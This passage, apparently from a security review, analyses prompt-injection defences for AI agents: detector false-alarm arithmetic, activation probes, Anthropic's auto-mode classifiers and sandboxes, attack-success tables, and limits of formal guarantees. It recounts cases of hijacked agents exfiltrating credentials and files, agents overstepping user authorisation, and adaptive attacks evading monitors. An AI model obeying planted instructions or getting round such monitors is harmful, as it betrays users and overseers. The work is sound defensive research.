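| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
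| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 8 per million | about 8 | about 10,000 | 0.08% |

Catching more attacks hardly changes this. With attacks at 0.1%, even if a detector caught every attack, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would make 49% of alarms correct. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit what such a system can do more than missed attacks do, and estimated that a detector on a small computer network would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000.

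The first and last rows of the table correspond to real measurements. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of roughly 200,000 CVs. On the open web, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about eight per million. The web search began with known phrases, so it will have missed attacks that were worded differently. An attacker who targets a particular agent will also choose pages that it is likely to read. The CV study also casts doubt on the 95% catch rate, because more than 90% of the injections it found contained no explicit instruction, whereas the attacks in AgentDojo are explicit commands.

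Kale and Vishwanath calculated how much checking their own probes would require, assuming that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack and that every alarm goes to a slower second check. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check, and the probe with matched negatives would send 74,000. At one second per check, that is 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 hours for the other. Since the million outputs contain only 10,000 attacks, at most 3% of the standard probe's alarms could be correct, and at most 14% of the other's. If attacks made up 0.1% of traffic, the same false-positive rates would produce about 309,000 and 66,000 checks, nearly all of them on outputs that carry no attack.

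Raising the threshold reduces the number of checks far more than changing the training data does. With the threshold that flags 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, the two probes needed 20,000 and 21,000 checks. These counts are low partly because AgentDojo's ordinary tool outputs contain little text that reads like an instruction. Kale and Vishwanath projected the counts for traffic in which half of all normal outputs contain a harmless instruction. At the stricter threshold, the standard probe would need 82,000 checks and the retrained one 73,000. At the default threshold, they would need 611,000 and 191,000. The advantage of matched negatives therefore depends on the threshold and the traffic, and nobody has measured it on real traffic.

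A false alarm does more harm when the system drops the flagged output without a second check. If an agent reads ten tool outputs during a task, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, almost 10% of harmless tasks will lose an output they need. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect for 15 text-based detectors. One flagged 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which was enough to block 69% of the tasks. Another classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence.

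### Controls for a credible evaluation

Liu's results also show that a detector can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA at a false-positive rate of 1%, more than any other detector, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its published training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA and, as short prompts, 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent. When Liu planted those 62 instructions inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had trained on and 55.8% of the ones it had not, so training on an attack's wording did not help it detect the attack in a new setting. The detector that did best on both agent benchmarks shared no data with either, but its training data did include documents and tool responses with planted instructions.

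Liu obtained the harmless examples by running the correct tool calls for each task without a language model. Running them again with an injection in place shows exactly which outputs the attack changed, and so gives reliable labels. A team with recorded tasks could build matched examples from its own tools in much the same way. Together with the other studies, this suggests several requirements for a test of a probe:

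- It should include a baseline of conversation statistics and a text classifier trained on the same data. A probe that beats neither gives no evidence that hidden states improve detection.
- It should compare attacks directly with clean twins and with harmless text in the same format. Comparing each only with ordinary inputs would have missed the problem with the banners.
- Some of the harmless text should be of a kind that the training data lacks, and whole applications, attack templates and datasets should be absent from training too.
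- The developers should fix the threshold without using the test labels, and then report the catch rate, the false-positive rate and the resulting number of checks or blocked tasks at a stated frequency of attacks.
- Attacks that the agent obeyed need a separate score, because a monitor that misses only attacks the agent would have ignored does little harm.
- Error margins should come from resampling whole tasks, since moments within one run resemble each other.

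The last requirement affects Kale and Vishwanath's own results. In familiar applications, they had only 48 to 163 successful attacks per model. The median catch rate rose from 79% with the standard probe to 95% with theirs, but the difference was statistically clear for only three of the six models. The reduction in false alarms is much better established because it appeared in every model.

Li and colleagues propose that when a probe fails such controls, researchers should claim only that it distinguishes clean inputs from one kind of attack on one dataset, not that it detects malicious content. Even a probe that passes has been tested only against attackers who did not adapt to it.

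## Activation monitors in deployed products

The detectors in the last two sections only raise alarms, so a product needs a way to respond to them. In a typical design, a monitor that uses little compute screens every tool output, a slower check examines anything suspicious, and permissions and sandboxes limit the damage if an attack gets past both. A sandbox is a restricted environment that keeps a program away from files and network connections it doesn't need.

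Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes one such system in detail. Claude Code is a coding agent that runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. It originally asked the user to approve each risky step. Users accepted 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. In auto mode, two automatic layers replace most of the approvals.

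Suppose the agent opens a web page that contains a command to send the programmer's passwords to a stranger. Before the agent reads the page, a "prompt-injection probe" scans it. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for, but the agent still reads the page. If the agent then tries to send the passwords, a classifier running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the action before it happens. The classifier checks shell commands and web requests, but not file reads or edits inside the project. It first gives a quick yes or no, and if it would block the action, it reasons at length and decides again. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person.

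The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs or the agent's explanations. A command planted in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the classifier can detect that the agent is sending passwords without the user's request even though it can't see the page. But it can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail in a tool call or made it up.

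| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. In an overeager action, the agent goes beyond what its user authorised while trying to help, so the 17% does not measure injections. All three rows describe the action classifier, and the post gives no error rates for the probe.

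Human approval is a weak baseline for judging a classifier. hyrax.dev's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic cited when it made auto mode the default for most subscribers. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands the researchers had inserted, while the classifier caught 89%.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

Because both layers sometimes miss, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, puts more weight on limits that apply regardless of what the model does. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write only inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user selects. Stored credentials stay outside the virtual machine, so code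 running inside it can't steal them.

These limits have failed too. Cowork needs to reach Anthropic's servers, so its network filter allowed that traffic. An outside researcher showed that a planted instruction could cause a user's files to be sent to an attacker through that route, even with the sandbox working as designed. Anthropic now blocks requests that do not carry the session's own credentials.

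In another case, an injection monitor had nothing to find because the instruction came from the user. During an internal exercise, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, which the employee pasted into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials, and the agent sent them out in 24 of 25 runs. This was a direct injection, and it did not conflict with anything the user had asked for. Anthropic concludes that only limits on outgoing traffic and on access to the credentials would have stopped it.

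### Does the injection probe read activations?

Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that its injection probe reads activations, although the word "probe" suggests it. According to the auto mode post, the probe scans tool outputs before they enter the agent's context. The agent has not yet computed activations for the text at that point, so an activation probe would need to run the text through a model separately, as PIShield does. The classifier that inspects tool results "can be a small, fast model" separate from the one doing the reasoning, according to the containment post.

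Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July report on the model's tests and safeguards, is more compatible with activation monitoring. It describes the probes as inspecting tool results before the model acts on them, which a monitor could do by reading the agent's own activations after the agent has processed the text. Different products may also use different monitors under the same name. Lindsey's December 2026 update confirms that Anthropic runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, though the team considers those tools too unreliable to be a primary defence.

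The clearest public account of an activation probe in an Anthropic product concerns misuse by users who try to get dangerous information out of the model, rather than planted instructions. The first version of this safeguard, called Constitutional Classifiers, checked the text of requests and replies. Anthropic reports that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. A replacement that checked each reply together with its request more than halved successful jailbreaks in human testing, but used 50% more computation.

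Constitutional Classifiers++ avoids most of that overhead by first screening all traffic with a linear probe, which reads activations that Claude computes anyway. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because an alarm leads to another check rather than a refusal. Anthropic found that the probe and the classifier catch different attacks, so the combination works better than either alone.

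The whole system adds an estimated 1% to computing costs, based on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Human attackers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works across many requests.

This is good evidence that a company can afford to run an activation probe on everything its model processes. The low refusal rate is less likely to carry over to prompt injection. A misuse monitor detects subjects such as chemical weapons, which few users raise. But ordinary emails and documents are full of harmless instructions, and these often set off Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes. The red-teaming tested the combined system, so its result doesn't show how hard the probe alone is to fool.

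Google DeepMind has also built activation probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. Its researchers found that such probes can fail when inputs differ from the training data, particularly when the inputs are much longer. A prompt injection monitor would face the same problem, since an agent's context grows with every tool output it reads.

### Attack rates with and without safeguards

The Opus 5 card reports attack success for coding agents, agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, and agents that browse the web. Anthropic tested the first two with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks through practice, and allowed it 200 attempts per scenario. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks on browsing agents, with ten attempts per scenario.

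The safeguards also differ between tests. Anthropic switched on only the injection probes in the coding and computer-use tests. In the browser test it switched on auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table gives results for models that reason before answering. A scenario counts as broken if any attempt succeeded.

| Surface and safeguard | Model | Successful attempts: without | Successful attempts: with | Scenarios broken: without | Scenarios broken: with |
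|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, probes | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, probes | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Coding, probes | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, probes | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
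| Computer use, probes | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Computer use, probes | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Browser, auto mode | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, auto mode | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, auto mode | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, auto mode | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

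In coding, the probes stopped about two-thirds of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against three of the four models. They made little difference for Mythos 5, where attacks succeeded in more scenarios with the probes than without them. That increase may be due to chance, because so few attacks succeeded.

The probes helped less in computer use than in coding. The card also covers runs in which Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 answered without reasoning first, which, with the runs in the table, makes seven configurations per surface. Across these, the number of broken scenarios fell from 103 to 70 out of 280 in coding but stayed at 33 out of 98 in computer use. Attacks in computer use succeeded less often with the probes, but an attacker with 200 attempts could still hijack the agent in as many scenarios as before. Anthropic does not explain why the surfaces differ.

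The choice of model affected resistance more than the probes did. Opus 5 without probes resisted coding attacks better than Opus 4.8 with them. This result might overstate the newer model's advantage, because Shade had practised on earlier models. But the gap was about as large in computer use, where Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test scenarios.

Newer models are not always more robust, though. VentureBeat reports from the Opus 4.8 card, published in May, that browser attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against Mythos Preview without safeguards. In a card published two months later, the rate for its successor, Mythos 5, was 29.7%. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 31.5% in both cards, which suggests that the test had not changed much. A team that relied on the model's own resistance would have become more vulnerable by upgrading, while auto mode reduced the success rate against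 Mythos 5 to zero.

That zero doesn't show what the probes contributed. They might have stopped nearly every attack, or the action classifier might have stopped most of them. Cowork always runs the probes, even for users who have not turned on auto mode, so no user has the configuration in the "without safeguards" column, and a test with probes alone would have matched a real product setting. Anthropic left that test out because it wanted to compare the bare model with its safest configuration.

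The coding and computer-use figures also don't measure how many attacks the probes detect. In Claude Code, the probe only adds a warning, which the agent may ignore, as agents sometimes ignored Dong and colleagues' reminder. If the tested probes work the same way, they may flag many more attacks than the drop in successful attempts suggests.

### Earlier models and repeated attempts

Safeguards have sometimes added little. Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, with an internal attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. Since the model stayed the same within each comparison, the improvement came from the safeguards, but they were tested together, so the figures don't show how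 much each one contributed.

The number of attempts affects the success rate even more. In February 2026, attacks through a graphical interface succeeded against Opus 4.6 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. The 78.6% and 57.1% figures correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and the Opus 5 card also reports 14 scenarios. If the scenarios were the same, the number in which an attack succeeded despite safeguards fell from eight with Opus 4.6 to one with Opus 5, in under six months.

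Repeated attempts also help attackers against Opus 4.7 on a different test, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The containment post gives an attack success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic has since stopped reporting that benchmark because its models' scores are too close to the maximum to tell the models apart.

None of these figures cover Anthropic's newest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their release on 9 November, almost four months after the Opus 5 card.

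### Comparing companies

Gray Swan has also run public competitions in which people try to hijack leading models with planted text. Dziemian and colleagues described a large one in March 2026. The benchmark that grew out of it uses 28 new scenarios, in which participants tried to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise systems or move money. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers helped to build it. The organisers kept 1,130 of the participants' attacks, choosing ones that worked across many models.

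Anthropic ran these attacks for the Opus 5 card and reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

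The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, so the probes did not contribute to their low rates. Anthropic reached the other models through their public services, which may include safeguards, so any advantage should go to its competitors. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody was refining them against Opus 5. The card marks Gemini 3.1 Pro's result as not comparable, because participants had developed some of the attacks against that model.

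A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The measured rate was 20.0%, so the successes must cluster in the scenarios where the model is weak. Extra attempts help an attacker most in those scenarios, and a company that publishes only an average conceals how vulnerable the model is in them.

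OpenAI reports less about adaptive attacks, at least in the documents that journalists have compared. According to VentureBeat, its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in a single section on known attacks through connectors, the links between a model and outside services. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October scores as 99.99% robustness to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones. The indirect score implies a failure rate of 2.87%, which can't be ranked against Anthropic's rates because the attacks differ and the number of attempts may too. Comparing OpenAI's two scores with each other is more informative, because it shows that the model is much weaker against instructions planted in a document or tool output, which is where an email assistant is exposed.

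There is less independent evidence on Google's latest models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, reports successful injections against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The company works on AI security, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, but that is a weak reason to dismiss a successful attack on even one model.

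Outside tests have also qualified Anthropic's best result. After the browser figures appeared, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the zero result "a big deal", given that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* recounts that in August the researcher Rehberger got past auto mode with Opus 5 in 60–80% of a few runs, although an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic had recorded no successes in 72 scenarios run ten times each. Five runs per configuration are too few to estimate a general success rate, but they show that the true rate is not zero everywhere.

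### What the published rates leave out

Neither the auto mode post nor the injection results in the Opus 5 card include a false-positive rate for the probes, so outsiders can't work out how many harmless tool outputs get a warning or how much useful work the warnings disrupt. Anthropic's 0.4% is the rate at which the action classifier blocks harmless actions, and the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++ concerns misuse. Anthropic also doesn't say in the card whether Shade could practise against the probes or only against the models. If it practised only against the models, the results with probes enabled may understate what an attacker who knew about the probes could do.

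Without a false-positive rate, the attack rates do not show that the probes can tell attacks from ordinary text. A system that attached a warning to every tool output might do about as well, as Dong and colleagues' blanket reminder did on the two largest models they defended. Anthropic could settle this by publishing three more figures for each surface: the share of attacks that the probes flag, the share of harmless outputs they flag, and the attack success rate when every output has the warning.

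## What a security guarantee would require

Three more figures from Anthropic would show much better how its probes handle the attacks in its tests, but a customer also needs to know about attacks that nobody has tried yet. A security claim covers those too. It has this form: for any text that a given attacker can supply within a given budget, the chance of a forbidden action is at most ε. In symbols,

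P(forbidden action | x) ≤ ε for every x in T

where T is the set of texts that the attacker can find and deliver within the budget.

The developer of the email assistant would have to fill in each term. The attacker might be a stranger who can email the user and knows which model and monitor the assistant runs, but has no access to the account. The budget might be 100 emails and a week of practice on a copy of the assistant. The forbidden action might be forwarding mail to an address the user has not approved, and ε might be one in 10,000. The developer also has to specify the versions of the model, monitor and tools, because the claim may be false for later versions.

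Benchmarks measure something else:

attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ P(forbidden action | x_i)

Here x_1 to x_n are attacks that somebody chose. The usual results for probes and patches, AUROC and flip rates, are averages too.

The average success rate of attacks can be low even when the claim is badly false. Suppose the assistant always obeys 1,000 of the million texts an attacker could write, and never obeys the rest. A benchmark that samples these texts at random would measure a success rate of about 0.1%. But an attacker who can practise on a copy of the assistant needs only about 1,000 tries to find a text that works, and that text then works every time. For an attacker with that budget, the claim is false for any ε below 1.

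### Zero successes in 129 trials

With auto mode on, no attack in Anthropic's browser test succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. Treat each scenario as one independent trial, and let p be the true success rate. The chance of seeing no success at all is (1 − p)^129. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) = 0.023

An agent that attackers can hijack in 2.3% of such scenarios would still pass the test one time in 20, so at 95% confidence the result rules out only rates above about 2.3%. After n trials with no successful attack, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. Supporting an ε of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 such trials, and supporting one in a million takes about three million.

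Experience with real users can't easily replace those trials. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool output causes an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. A company could therefore have many such failures without detecting them.

Similar trials also provide less evidence than independent ones. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested an agent on 47 difficult combinations of a banking task and an attack, three times each. With two of their three models, the agent resisted the attack in all 141 runs. Because repeats of one combination tend to end the same way, they computed their confidence interval from the 47 combinations, and its upper limit was a 7.6% failure rate. Treating the 141 runs as independent would have given a misleadingly low limit of 2.7%.

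Running more trials of the same kind doesn't measure a model's resistance to attacks missing from the test. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attacked cases per model. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any extra defence, so the upper limit of the confidence interval for its attack success rate is 0.4%. Yet in Anthropic's comparison between companies, attacks from a public competition succeeded against GPT-5.5 within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time. The two results are compatible because a confidence interval only accounts for chance variation among similar attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating their result as evidence of general robustness.

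### From chosen cases to every case

A mechanism found inside the model could explain untested cases as well as tested ones, but it would support a guarantee only if no other mechanism produced compliance. A patch that turns compliance into resistance identifies one state that matters on the tested prompts, and other prompts may cause the forwarding call through a different mechanism. In Wen and colleagues' main run on Qwen3-4B, even patches at the most effective layer left about 8% of compliant runs unchanged.

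He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how much evidence each kind of claim needs. An experimenter who wants to assert something about a mechanism, with at most a probability α of being wrong, needs on average at least

n ≥ log(1/α) / D

interventions. D measures how much each intervention reveals about the difference between the real mechanism and the nearest one that would make the claim false. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, that is about 300 interventions. If D is zero, no amount of data is enough.

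They then tested claims about attention heads in seven open models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Finding one working set is sufficient to show that some small set of heads can carry an answer. They certified 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. To show that no smaller set is enough, they had to rule out every candidate, which took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs. Showing that a particular state can cause compliance is like the first task, while showing that nothing else can is like the second and takes more interventions as the number of combinations grows. All these certificates also concern prompts drawn at random from a fixed task, so even a complete list of the heads involved would not cover a prompt that an attacker wrote to use different ones.

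He and colleagues also found that informal practice overstates such results. Researchers usually score many candidates on one batch of prompts and report the best. With 100 prompts, this method produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts it still did so 16% of the time. Published figures for the best layer or the best direction may be overstated for the same reason.

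An explanation may also change when the wording does. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used sparse autoencoders and similar replacement networks for five families of small models to compare the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. For the autoencoders of Llama 3.2 1B, the worst single-word substitution they found left roughly 16 of the 20 features in place on average across layers, and rewriting the whole sentence left about 12. Some of this change probably reflects the models themselves, which are also fragile. In GPT-2, 21% of the single-word changes altered the predicted next token. A finding about one email therefore may not hold for a reworded copy. The sources of text can change too. Anthropic notes that a remote tool can start to behave differently at any time after a user has approved it.

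Updates to the model cause a similar problem. Wen and colleagues' probe was just as accurate on Qwen3-4B after instruction training, but the training increased the difference between compliant and resistant activations at layer 32 by 74%. A threshold or steering strength set before training might no longer suit the model afterward. In one language model, He and colleagues found that the smallest sufficient set of heads grew from two to three and shrank back during the second half of training. Three sibling models recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads to do so, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed three. Anthropic reports most of its tests on the final snapshot of Opus 5, which is the right version to test for claims about Opus 5, but someone has to repeat the tests for each successor.

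Most monitors also detect whether the input contains an injection, while the guarantee concerns whether the model takes a forbidden action. Such a monitor could still support the guarantee if it missed at most 1% of injections, whatever their wording, and the system blocked everything it flagged. Then at most 1% of injections could lead to a forbidden action. Nobody has shown such a limit for arbitrary wording, and blocking every flagged text would also remove many harmless ones. Predicting the action directly is harder. In Wen and colleagues' agent tests, probes that perfectly identified poisoned tool outputs were close to chance on AgentDojo at predicting whether the agent would comply.

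The main obstacle to turning an average result into a guarantee is that attackers adapt. Wen and colleagues report that their best detector's recall, the share of attacks it caught, was 1.00 on attacks written without the detector in mind but fell to 0.48 against an attacker who targeted it. A claim about an attacker who knows the defence has to start from the lower figure, and a more skilled attacker might reduce it further.

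### Layers that fail together

Engineers rarely have a guarantee of this strength for ordinary software either. Anthropic isolates agents with gVisor and seccomp, two tools that restrict what a program can ask of the operating system. It says it trusts them because capable attackers have tested them for far longer than AI agents have existed. Security cases of this kind combine a track record, tests and several imperfect barriers. A probe that catches most attacks can be a useful part of such a case, as long as engineers assume no more about it than the evidence supports.

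The usual error is to multiply the failure rates. Suppose a model obeys 2% of attacks and a monitor misses 5%. The system fails when both happen:

P(both fail) = P(model obeys) × P(monitor misses, given that the model obeys)

If a model obeys 2% of attacks and a monitor misses 5%, the system's failure rate depends on how much the two groups overlap. If the monitor's misses are independent of what the model obeys, the system fails on 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of attacks. If the monitor misses every attack that the model obeys, the system fails on 2%, and the monitor prevents none of these failures even though it catches 95% of attacks. If a targeted attack raises the miss rate to 52%, as it did for Wen and colleagues' detector, the system fails on about 1% of attacks even when the misses are independent of what the model obeys.

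The important miss rate is the probe's rate on attacks that the model obeys. Kale and Vishwanath's results give some reason for optimism, because most of their models obeyed a much smaller share of the attacks that the probe missed than of those it caught. But those attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knows about both the probe and the model's own resistance will deliberately look for text that gets past both.

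Layers are more likely to fail independently when they rely on different things. The attack that halved the recall of Wen and colleagues' detector lowered a separate text classifier's recall only from 0.63 to 0.60. This is encouraging, though the attacker had not tried to beat both at once. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, by contrast, the model and its monitors all judged the request by what the user seemed to want, so they shared a blind spot. A network filter would not share it, because it does not depend on interpreting the text.

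Internal evidence can also help a security case by revealing faults that behavioural tests miss. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback connections and one without, whose outputs match exactly at a particular delay, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can tell them apart. When the researchers could also read one interior unit, about 17 trials gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right network.

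A language model that represents sources correctly and one that has memorised common attacks may get the same benchmark score. An experiment that changes the source signal but not the words, as Zverev and colleagues' did, can tell the two apart before an attacker does. The result can justify rejecting a system or testing it harder, but it cannot by itself justify a small ε, because a fault may lie in something the experiment didn't test.

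### Proofs from an explanation of the model

Some researchers want to turn explanations into proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and then copies whatever it attends to.

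Such a model has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove its accuracy by trying them all. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to write shorter proofs. Each proof combines a calculation on the model's weights with an argument that the result cannot exceed the true accuracy. The researchers had to assume the worst case for anything the explanation left out.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
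|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the model's three internal paths separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the paths work | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The true accuracy is 99.9% in every row. The shorter proofs establish less because the explanation isn't exact, and the errors it leaves out could in principle combine in the most harmful way. Two other proofs, about as long as the shortest one, used less of the explanation. One established only 35% accuracy and the other almost nothing, so understanding the model did help a short proof establish more.

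Even the 95.3% would not be a security claim, because it bounds an average over all inputs. Nearly 790,000 of them could still fail, and an attacker would pick from those.

Gross and colleagues wrote their proof strategies by hand for one toy task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. The obstacle is the way errors build up. If e(l) is the largest possible error after layer l, then

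e(l) ≤ K(l) × e(l−1) + new error at layer l

where K(l) is the most that layer l can magnify a difference between two inputs. With K = 2 in each of 24 layers, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to almost 17,000, even if no layer added any error of its own. Real errors may partly cancel, but a proof can't assume that they do. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave informative bounds within single feed-forward layers and none for the whole model.

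Other work proves something about every input in a limited set, which is closer in form to a security claim. Ladner and Althoff took all the synonyms of each word in a sentence, enclosed their vectors in a continuous region, and computed the largest possible gap between a layer of the model and the replacement network that explains it. Retraining the replacement network for GPT-2's sixth layer cut this certified gap by about 90%. Yet they could prove survival under every substitution for only two or three of its 20 strongest features. Their verifier can't yet follow a set of inputs through more than one layer at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly certifies properties of attention, such as whether the same tokens keep receiving the most attention when the input changes slightly. These proofs cover only small changes to a given input,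 but an attacker can write a new email.

Another line of research tries to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to occur. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the Alignment Research Center, describes a method that uses a network's weights to calculate how its activations are distributed at each layer, without running any inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. That is attractive because ordinary testing needs three million trials without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a million. So far, the work covers only networks with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs. Applying the method to a language model would take more than scaling up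 the calculation, because no one has a formula for the distribution of emails that attackers will write.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, does not depend on understanding the model. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it as combining labels that follow data from untrusted sources with two language models that have different privileges. The privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never what the tools return. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and can return values, such as a summary, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the developer's policies before each tool call.

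For the email assistant, the program would fetch the latest message, pass it to the quarantined model for a summary and show the result to the user. A planted command to forward the inbox might completely control the quarantined model's output, and the summary could then be false. But nothing would be forwarded, because the program contains no forwarding call and the email can't add one.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. The property holds even if the attacker fully controls the quarantined model, so it holds for any wording and any number of attempts. It doesn't cover the values inside permitted calls. If the user asks the assistant to reply to a message, the attacker may influence the reply or even its recipient. Policies are meant to prevent this, for example by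 blocking the assistant from sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted source. *CaMeLoT* objects that these policies are local in time, which makes it hard to express rules about a whole sequence of actions.

A guarantee like this depends on the software that enforces it. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking that could leak secrets, and note that it has no formal proof of soundness. Their own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every value carries a label for secrecy and trust. They proved that untrusted input can't change the probabilities of trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes or through data the program explicitly endorses. They checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean, and the proofs apply to the interpreter that actually runs the agent.

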